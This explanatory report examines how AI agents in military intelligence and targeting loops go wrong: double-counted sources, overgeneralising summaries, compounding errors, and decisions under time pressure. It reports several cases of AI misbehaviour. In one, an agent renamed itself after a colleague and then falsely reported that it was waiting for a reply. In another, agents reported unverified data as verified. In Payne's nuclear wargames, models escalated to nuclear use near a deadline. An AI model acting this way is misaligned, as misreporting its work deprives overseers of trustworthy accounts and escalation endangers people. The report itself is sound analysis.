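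Now suppose three informants watch every truck independently, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. All three will report a mortar for 25.6 of the 50 armed trucks (50 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and for 7.6 of the 950 harmless ones (950 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). When all three report a mortar, they are therefore right in 25.6 cases out of 33.2, or about 77 per cent.

Statisticians do the same sum faster with odds, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. Each independent report multiplies the first number by four, which gives 64 to 19 after three reports, or 77 per cent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 19, or 17 per cent. A commander willing to strike at 75 per cent would do so on three independent reports, but if two of them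 are copies, the truck is nearly five times as likely to be harmless as armed.

Real reports often fall between these cases. If the police had driven past the truck before repeating the tip, and the liaison officer had asked a colleague about it, each might have added a little evidence. With a factor of 1.5 for each instead of four, the odds would be 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 per cent. An agent cannot choose the right factor unless it knows how each report came about. Comparing the texts will not help much, because the police rewrote the shopkeeper's story in their own words.

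*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts who discussed the ship with the state-run Global Times recommended checking AI output against multiple sources. That is sensible as long as the sources are independent. An agent that checked the mortar claim against the police report and the liaison officer's message would find complete agreement but no independent confirmation.

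The phrasing of a request can also distort the evidence. Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to Central Command, has warned about asking a system only for confirming evidence. A second informant, just as reliable as the first, might say that there is no mortar and the load is melons. This report is four times as likely if the truck is harmless as if it is carrying a mortar, so it cancels out the first report and returns the probability to 5 per cent. An agent told to "find evidence of a mortar" may leave out the second report, and the commander would then still put the probability at 17 per cent, even though every sentence in the agent's answer could be accurate. None of the accounts of the Chinese ship gives the wording of the analyst's question.

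### How often do models distort what they summarise?

Experiments on civilian texts suggest that some of these faults are common. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the originals. A typical change turns "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". This omits the limits of the study and presents a past result as a general fact, so the reader becomes more confident than the study justifies.

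DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Explicitly asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them roughly twice as likely to overgeneralise. It isn't clear why, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with a prompt instruction.

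A conclusion broader than its source can still be true, since many drugs that work in a trial also work in other patients. The share of summaries that would have misled a doctor is therefore presumably lower than these rates, which count every summary that went beyond its source. Intelligence reports differ from scientific papers and may be easier or harder to summarise. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Their successors are much more capable in general but may not summarise better, since the newer models in this study tended to do worse than the older ones.

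*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how faithfully language models summarise long documents, using 26 recently published novels that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each novel was too long to process at once, so the software summarised it in parts and then merged the summaries, much as a headquarters might combine reports from its units. People who had read the books checked 3,158 claims from the summaries and judged about 90 per cent of the best model's claims to be faithful.

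If 90 per cent of claims are accurate, a summary with ten claims will contain one false claim on average. Many of the errors concerned events or the state of a character, and readers could detect them only by reasoning from several parts of the book. The summaries also left out important material and gave too much space to the ending. An agent that did the same might favour the latest messages about the truck over the 14:00 observation that nobody could identify the load. Language models did poorly when Kim, Chang and colleagues asked them to find the unfaithful claims. These were 2024 models and the material was fiction, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often Maven or Agent Network would err.

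Even a much lower rate would matter because so many people now use these tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious distortion, 20 million prompts would produce 2,000 distorted answers. Most would end up in routine paperwork and do little harm, but nobody outside the department knows how many would reach an intelligence report.

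### Would readers follow the sources?

The obvious remedy is for the summary to cite its sources. Claim-level citations, which link each statement to the passage it is based on, are more precise than a list of sources at the end, which tells the reader little about which source supports which sentence. In the summary of the truck report, "to attack the next convoy" would have nothing to link to, and software could mark the phrase as unsupported before anyone read it. A link from "confirm the weapon" would lead to a drone report in which the analyst could not identify the load.

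Citations of this kind help less with repeated sources. The bad summary could link to both the police report and the liaison officer's message. Both links would work, and together they would make the claim look better supported than it is. To reveal the repetition, the system has to record where each report's information came from, so that it can display "three reports, one origin". That requires the police to identify the shopkeeper, at least by a code, and intelligence services have good reasons to hide their informants. A reader may also lack the clearance to open the cited report.

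The links between a summary and its sources can also be wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked people to check the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. Current systems are probably better, but an agent that invents an inference could also cite a real document for it.

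Somebody also has to open the link, and in everyday use hardly anyone does. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of the visits where a summary appeared. Unopened links may even do harm, because *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that references and links increased people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented.

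Intelligence officers would presumably open more than 1 per cent of the links, because they have training and a duty to check, and the consequences are far more serious than for somebody looking up a recipe. But they also have less time. American forces struck 340 targets a day in Iran, and at that rate, spending one minute on each of five claims per target would take about 28 hours of work a day. A headquarters could assign four people to the job at little expense for a military campaign, but it would have to decide in advance that their checks are allowed to delay a strike.

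Designers can also make the evidence harder to skip. They could show the original words next to each claim, so that "which the analyst cannot identify" appears on the same screen as "confirm the weapon". They could also keep a visible mark on any conclusion that came from a model, and make sure that reformatting doesn't remove it. With such a mark on the report about the Chinese ship, commanders would have known from the outset that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and officials might have gone back to the manifest before the aircraft took off.

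## How does one error spread through the loop?

Error propagation occurs when a mistake made at one step carries into later steps. Suppose an AI agent mistakes a load of irrigation pipes for a mortar. It looks up the weapon's range, finds that a bridge is within it, warns a convoy and asks for a strike. The agent performs these later steps competently, but they are all wrong because they treat the mortar as a fact.

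Most of the evidence on how errors spread comes from civilian tasks, such as adding numbers, analysing data and answering questions from the web. The one experiment with military material uses exam questions. There seems to be no public study that follows an error through a real military loop.

### Where do errors enter?

The exam questions come from *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presented at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026. *ARMOR 2025* uses rules from three American sources: the Law of War manual, a Marine Corps text on the rules of engagement (which define when troops may use force) and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Language models turned the rules into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. In one question, a strike on an important target will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the strike may go ahead only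 if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

Johns and colleagues tested 21 models on the questions, without worked examples or a prompt to reason step by step. They list averages for 20 of the models, from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Guessing among three options would average 33 per cent. The questions fall into 12 categories, which they relate to the stages of the OODA loop. They conclude that models are more reliable at observing (finding the facts stated in a scenario) than at orienting and deciding, which require weighing competing values or resolving an ambiguity.

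This is plausible, but the published numbers don't establish it. Johns and colleagues give no score for any stage, and some of their category results suggest the opposite. They place "operational moral reasoning" under observing, and it was among the weakest categories. They place "positive identification and hostile intent" under orienting and "weapons control status" under deciding, and the best models did very well on both. As in *WARBENCH*, the models receive facts that are already written down, so observing is easier than in the field. The researchers note that the test leaves out uncertain sensors and tasks with several steps.

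Errors can also enter while an agent is fetching information. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 records of three models working with files and databases. Some models guessed how a database was organised when they could have checked. Some replaced a missing item with a similar one, as an agent might use the nearest match if it couldn't find the truck's number plate in a register. Irrelevant data also misled them. These were older models running without step-by-step reasoning, and Roig works for a company that sells AI systems, so the study is more useful as a list of failures to look for than as a guide to how often they happen.

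### How fast do small errors add up?

The simplest model of accumulation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. At 98 per cent per step, a 20-step run succeeds 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20), so about one run in three contains an error. A check that catches and corrects half of the errors raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent and the success rate of the run to 82 per cent.

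| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Step at which the chance of an error-free run drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 35 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to make an optimistic point. The number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its success rate on each step, and this number grows very quickly as *p* approaches 1. Raising *p* from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the number of steps, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

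If a commander wants a 20-step run to succeed 99 times in 100, the formula requires each step to be 99.95 per cent reliable, or about one error in 2,000 steps. The best average in *ARMOR 2025* was 95.4 per cent. If each step were that reliable, a 20-step run would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. This isn't a forecast, because exam questions are not steps in a loop, but it shows that a high score on single questions is little evidence that a long run will succeed.

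Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, apply this concern to the Brazilian armed forces. They want designers to treat reliability over long runs as a requirement and to report it by number of steps, because defence operations often consist of long sequences of decisions that depend on each other, from tracking a threat to recommending a countermeasure. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, but its description of these linked decisions conflicts with the assumption that errors are independent.

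### Why don't errors stay independent?

Later steps use the results of earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the mistakes that models made in long data-analysis sessions. Between 52 per cent (for GPT-5.4) and 69 per cent (for Kimi K2.6) of failures came from losing track of the work over many turns, and the rest were ordinary errors such as those in coding and planning. The largest group of failures from losing track consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong earlier result. The agent made the same kind of error when it correctly calculated the range of a mortar that didn't exist.

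An error of this kind is hard to trace because the step where the failure shows up may contain no mistake. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to diagnose failed agent runs, and the best model, GPT-5.1, was right in only 18 per cent of cases. Their own method, which first turns the run into a graph of steps and dependencies, did better, but it still found the right step in at most about a third of cases on the harder of two public sets of runs.

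Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent misidentifies 2 per cent of loads and a second agent with the same error rate checks its work. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one load in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). If the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong about one load in 100, 25 times as often. A check that catches half the errors would raise the success rate of the 20-step run from 67 to 82 per cent, but one that catches only a tenth would raise it to 70 per cent.

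An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives some support for this. They took several answers from the same model at each step and used the majority answer, which helped only a little. The experiment covered one family of small models on a simple arithmetic task. But a headquarters that treats five agents running on one model as five separate analysts would be making the same mistake as when it counts the shopkeeper's tip three times.

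### What happens when an agent reads its own mistakes?

An agent's output goes back into its context window, where the model reads it with everything else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode off. The model processed a list of 400 records one at a time and wrote down how many it had seen so far. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

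Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number without correcting it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. An agent that tallies enemy vehicles could presumably carry a false number forward in the same way, but nobody on the battlefield has a perfect record to remind it with.

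Extra text can also cause errors, even when it is meant to help the agent. Irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the task's rules before each step, the model made errors recognising repeated records within 25 steps in every run. Even without added text, the model became more likely late in the task to mistake new records for ones it had already seen. The same fault in an agent monitoring a road would cause it to mistake a newly arrived truck for one it saw the day before.

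Sinha and colleagues also asked whether a model makes more new errors when its context contains its old ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first turn right, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

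To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake.

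Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models for getting the task right more than for continuing the text. They also point out that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers each turn afresh. Since most current agents use reasoning models, this effect may be a smaller problem now than in 2025.

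With reasoning, old errors no longer caused new ones, but the result doesn't show that the models corrected the total. The test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total was already wrong. An early error could therefore still carry through to later turns. For example, an agent could accept a false report of a mortar and then calculate every range and travel time correctly from it.

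The same feedback happens on a larger scale when an agent's report enters a database and another agent finds it a week later. In *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), psychologist Brandt Smith describes how this happens in organisations. A targeting process works well at first, so staff ask fewer questions. The enemy then changes its habits, but the system keeps producing coherent recommendations from an outdated picture. The essay includes an illustrative simulation but no real cases, so it can't show how common this is.

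The danger is greatest when the record of success is wrong, like the report that lists a farmer's truck as a destroyed mortar. If troops strike ten trucks and log ten destroyed mortars when only two of the trucks carried mortars, an agent that checks the log to assess an eleventh truck will find all ten earlier trucks recorded as carrying mortars.

### How long does an error stay hidden?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best figures so far, drawn from 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The tasks were civilian, mostly answering questions and writing programs in closed test environments. For each run, the researchers identified the step where the fatal error entered and the step where the "symptom" appeared, meaning the final wrong answer or the end of the run.

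Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through. The median number of steps between an error and its symptom was 5 for fabrications (where an agent asserts something it never observed), 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread observations. The last figure is based on only ten cases.

Suppose a military agent takes ten seconds per step and misreads the pipes as a mortar. At the median distance, the failure becomes plain after about 85 seconds. If the agent sends a strike request at the fifth step, the request goes out after 50 seconds, about 35 seconds before the failure is plain. Anyone who reviews the request then will see a consistent account of a mortar near a bridge.

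Ten seconds is a reasonable assumption. Wang and colleagues describe another agent, in a simulated software company, that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. It was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

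A shorter response latency (the time from an observation to the agent's answer) would not change the order of events. At one second a step, the request would go out after five seconds and the symptom would appear after 8.5. If the correction depends on a picture from a second drone that needs three minutes to arrive, a faster agent will take more steps on the wrong assumption before it receives the picture.

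The differences between the three kinds of error may not mean much. The low figure for fabrications may partly reflect short runs, which limit how long an error can stay hidden. Fabrications were common in a system whose runs had a median length of nine steps, and rare in one whose runs were several times longer. Some errors also lasted far longer than the medians suggest. Across the runs with numbered steps, the mean distance was about 18 steps and the longest was 126.

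Claude traced the errors, and no human team repeated the work. In the runs that already had a human label, Claude's choice of origin was within one step of that label 59 per cent of the time. The two labels answer slightly different questions, so some disagreement was likely, but Bi and colleagues got poor results from language models, which is a reason to treat the step counts as estimates.

There was often a chance to notice the error before the symptom appeared. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually tried again or changed the plan, but no response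 fully removed the original error. An agent would be doing the same thing if it replanned the strike on the truck without checking again whether there is a mortar.

### Can agents correct themselves?

A study of failed runs understates how well agents recover from errors, because it leaves out the runs in which they recovered and succeeded. Even among failed runs, Wang and colleagues found cases in which agents had fixed a real error and then failed because of a different one. Bi and colleagues warn that an early mistake is a poor predictor of failure in stronger agents, which may fix it themselves.

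The research organisation METR has the best-known evidence that agents are improving. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had been doubling about every 207 days. It also found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

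It is less clear how much of this growth comes from repairing errors and how much from making fewer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human, as in the simple model of accumulation. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, as one would expect if agents recover from early errors.

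*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves averaged over many tasks cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 10 per cent. The average risk at the first step is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk has dropped to about 2.2 per cent, although no task has become safer. A commander therefore shouldn't assume that an agent has become more reliable because it has reached the twentieth step.

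Telling an agent to check its work does not reliably help. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), asking models to reconsider can lead them to change right answers to wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models start fewer self-checks, and benefit less from them, when their context contains a lot of extra material, as it usually would for an agent in a headquarters.

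Sometimes the agent doesn't yet have the information it needs. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that arise in the middle of long tasks. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The models reasoned longest about the hardest choices, which suggests that they recognised them as hard, but the deciding evidence seems to appear only later in the task. Similarly, an agent can't find out what is under the cover on the truck by thinking longer about the 14:00 film.

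The newest models also have this problem. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can program working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Part of that drop may come from longer scenes being harder in other ways. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell least when it worked through OpenAI's coding software, so the tools around a model also seem to affect how far scores fall.

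### What if the action cannot be undone?

A time horizon measures whether a run ends well, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that this includes the agent's own recovery along the way. A programming agent can write a faulty line, see a test fail and fix it, and the run still counts as a success. Suppose that an agent makes a serious error in 40 of 100 runs and repairs 30 of them, so that 90 runs succeed. If an irreversible action comes before the repair in half of those 30, only 75 runs succeed, even though the agent is just as good at correcting itself.

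A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for a strike. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent, and that it had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95 per cent with any confidence. If risk is constant throughout a task, as Ord first proposed, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has a 99 per cent horizon of only about 14 minutes. If risk starts high and then falls, the 99 per cent horizon is even shorter, at a little over two minutes on a curve that matches a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. Both figures extrapolate far beyond what the data can support, but they show how an agent could complete a 16-hour task half of the time and still be unsafe for a task of a few minutes.

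Recovery also depends on feedback. METR noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. A programmer can see a test fail within seconds, without doing any harm, but the result of a strike is known only afterwards, if somebody inspects what was hit. Sinha and colleagues describe self-correction as promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

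Many steps in a military loop meet that description. An agent can repeat a search, rewrite a report or send a drone back, and better self-correction makes all of these more reliable. It can even help with the strike, if the strike comes late enough for the error to be caught first. Officials could still stop the boarding of the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air, but a gun crew can't call back a shell. If the agent near the bridge had been allowed to request a second picture but not a strike, its misreading would probably have wasted a minute and a half of drone time.

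## What does a shortage of time do to an agent's decisions?

Suppose the pickup truck near the bridge drives off while an AI agent is still working out what to recommend. The lack of time can spoil the recommendation in three ways. The recommendation can be right but arrive after the truck has gone. It can be worse because the agent had less time to reason or because somebody installed a smaller, faster model. It can also be different because somebody told the agent about a deadline, even if the agent has all the time it needs. A faster model helps with lateness, but it may reason less well, and it doesn't address how an agent reacts to a deadline.

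Most of the evidence on lateness comes from video games. The evidence on smaller models comes partly from written military scenarios, and the main study of deadlines uses simulated nuclear crises. There seem to be no public measurements from a real operation.

### When does a good decision arrive too late?

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of delay, response latency and action age. If an agent observes the truck at time *o* and answers at time *r*, and its action takes effect at time *a*, the response latency is *r* − *o* and the action age is *a* − *o*. Action age therefore also includes the delay between the answer and its effect. The result depends on where the truck is at time *a*, but the agent chose the action from a picture taken at time *o*.

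One example is Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake around a board. The game moved forward every 667 milliseconds. A model chose a left turn that was safe on the board it had been shown, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved further down, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to measure how much such delays matter. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. The models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal moves. While a model works on its answer, the game continues with the last instruction still in force. The researchers also ran the tasks with the game paused during each answer. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a target, such as 260 lines in Tetris.

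One experiment used six types of game to compare GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, with Jev, a "decision model" that only scores the options on a list. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 on average and Jev scored 13.51. Jev took about half a second per answer. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds, during which the snake in one of the games moves about 28 steps without a new instruction.

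A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 316 metres in the time GPT-6.1-sol takes to respond and about 9 metres in the time Jev takes. If a drone's camera covers 200 metres of road, the truck would be out of view by the time GPT-6.1-sol responded but still in view when Jev did.

The difference between the models matters less for a strike, because action age includes other delays. Suppose a commander needs 60 seconds to approve a request and the weapon needs 30 seconds to arrive. With the slower model, the action age is 109 seconds and the truck travels 1.8 kilometres in that time. With the faster model, the action age is about 90 seconds and the truck travels 1.5 kilometres. The faster model shortens the action age by only 17 per cent, so somebody has to keep tracking the truck with either model.

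Speed alone did not produce good scores in the games either. The fastest of the 13 models answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42 out of 100. The highest-scoring model, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62, which is still poor. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol at its medium reasoning setting, and a lower setting would presumably have been faster. When they changed the pace of the game, they also changed the clock information that the models saw, so part of the difference between paused and running games could come from how a model reacts to being told about the time.

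### Do better models lose more?

The same reversal appears in a simulated rescue, a setting a little closer to an emergency. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a simulator in which a robot saves valuable objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind. The simulator normally stops while the robot's model is thinking. The researchers instead advanced it by 30 frames for every second of thought, and scored each model by the share of the objects' total value that it rescued.

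In the fire, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.77 to 0.10 when the simulator didn't wait for its decisions. The model needed about 13 seconds per decision and managed only four actions per run. GPT-3.5, a much older model, ranked sixth of seven language models when the simulator waited. It ranked first when the simulator didn't wait, with an average score of 0.25 across the three disasters. A simple program that followed fixed rules took 26 actions per run and scored 0.19, better than five of the seven language models.

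These response times depend on the equipment as well as the model. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, yet it was the slowest in the test at 14 seconds, so the hardware or the way the researchers ran it probably explains part of the ranking. Still, all seven models did worse in every disaster once their thinking time counted.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed the influence of hardware by measuring time in tokens instead of seconds. In their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game moves on after a model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. The gym's three games are crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. The researchers used DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, and V3, which answers directly.

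An agent that used R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. Even a good plan could fail because it was made for a situation that no longer existed. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while R1 was reasoning, and the agent then followed the outdated plan into a wall.

The value of speed depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in the fighting game Street Fighter and in a simulated stock exchange. In Street Fighter, agents that responded 20 per cent faster consistently beat slower ones, and small models could do well because the game needs little strategy. On the exchange, faster agents got better prices, but small models often misread the market and lost what they had gained from speed. In both tests, results improved as the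 researchers made the models faster, then got worse once the models lost too much quality.

Defending a ship against a missile is more like Street Fighter, since almost any reasonable response is better than a late one. A fast wrong answer can do more harm than no answer when an agent is deciding whether a truck carries a mortar, which makes that task more like trading. If a headquarters used one model for both jobs, the model would probably be a bad choice for one of them.

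Designers also have to decide what happens while the agent is thinking. In RealtimeBench the last instruction stays in force, and in the rescue simulator the robot stands still. For the truck, a sensible default would be to keep the camera on it and hold off on any strike. There is no safe default against an incoming missile, since doing nothing lets it hit.

### What is lost when the agent thinks less?

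An agent can avoid being late by thinking less, but it may then make worse decisions when the task is hard. When V3 chose each move in the gym without long reasoning, its score hardly changed as the clock sped up, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. In one case, the model responded to the current board in time and steered the snake to the nearest apple. It had not worked out where the move would lead, and the snake was trapped three moves later.

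Cutting off a reasoning model before it finished reasoning was even worse. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at its token limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. R1 made useful moves mainly when its reasoning finished in time, and otherwise it usually produced no move. A commander who sets a strict time limit on a reasoning model could therefore get no answer rather than a hasty one.

The military evidence on this point comes from Li and colleagues, who also used their 136 written scenarios to test missing and contradictory information. A unit in the field may have to run a model on its own equipment if the enemy jams its communications, so the researchers ran three small models on a gaming laptop and compared their decision times with a five-second limit. They also compressed the models by storing each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) in 4 bits instead of 16,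 which saves memory and usually time.

| Model | Seconds per decision, 16-bit | Seconds per decision, 4-bit | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.5 | 18.4 | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.2 | 20.3 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8 | 17.1 | 31.0% | 7.5% |

Compression cut the models' decision times by about a third, but they still exceeded the time limit in more than 85 per cent of scenarios. It also cut legal compliance by 62 to 76 per cent. Legal compliance is the share of occasions on which a model could have broken the laws of war but recommended something lawful. The quality of the models' decisions fell by less. Phi-3 Mini's score, for example, fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

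Other compression methods might be faster. Kang and colleagues report that 4-bit formats the chip supports directly can make a model run up to four times as fast as it does at 16 bits. Even at that speed, the three models would need about seven or eight seconds, and these formats often severely degrade the output.

The laptop test is limited evidence about time pressure because Li and colleagues let the models finish and timed them. The scores don't show what a model would have recommended if it had been forced to decide in five seconds. The models were also weak even at full precision, giving lawful recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 running in a data centre. Replacing Claude with Phi-3 Mini to avoid depending on a radio link would reduce the share of lawful recommendations far more than compressing Phi-3 Mini would.

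For larger models, better evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who turned on a reasoning mode in the five of their nine models that had one. This raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average and decision quality by only 0.02. In their written reasoning, the models more often checked that the target was not a protected site or that the expected harm was proportionate before recommending a strike, which may explain the gain in compliance.

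The gain of 3.8 points is larger when measured as a share of the violations committed without reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro broke the law on 11.5 per cent of occasions without reasoning and 8.5 per cent with it, so reasoning prevented about a quarter of its violations. The figures for the other three large models are similar. Reasoning helped Qwen3.5-4B least, preventing about 6 per cent of its violations. It was the only small model with a reasoning mode, and a unit might carry a model of that size into the field.

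Li and colleagues published no decision times for the reasoning mode, so readers can't calculate how much each extra second helps. As a quicker alternative, they suggest instructing the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This seems worth trying, but their figures come from the models' full reasoning modes and don't show that a short list would work as well.

### Does a deadline change what an agent wants to do?

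An agent may also behave differently when it is given a deadline. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

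The models played 21 games, including one for each model against itself. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew which turn would be the last. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

GPT-5.2 won more with a deadline because it escalated more. On Payne's scale of actions, 125 is a nuclear signal, 450 is the use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest level per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

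In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and chose a broad nuclear campaign on the last one, even though it had written several turns earlier that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". It described the campaign as controlled and limited to military targets. A random event in the simulation, meant to imitate accidents in war, then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. This also happened in another game, and GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself.

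The study's deadline was a number of turns, and nothing suggests that the models had less time to think on each turn. The study therefore helps separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of lateness and shortened reasoning, but its result may not apply to an agent told to answer within ten seconds.

The scenarios may also explain the change. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it was part of. Some of the deadline games were about the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike, and GPT-5.2 may have reacted to those stakes. Payne thinks the deadline is the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. A cleaner test would run the same scenario twice and change only the deadline.

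The escalation may also have been a sensible response to the rules. If a losing player can't recover after the final turn, it has little to lose by taking a gamble on that turn. People facing a final deadline might do the same, but the games included no human players for comparison. Even if the behaviour made sense in the games, it would be no safer in a real crisis, where the consequences continue after the deadline.

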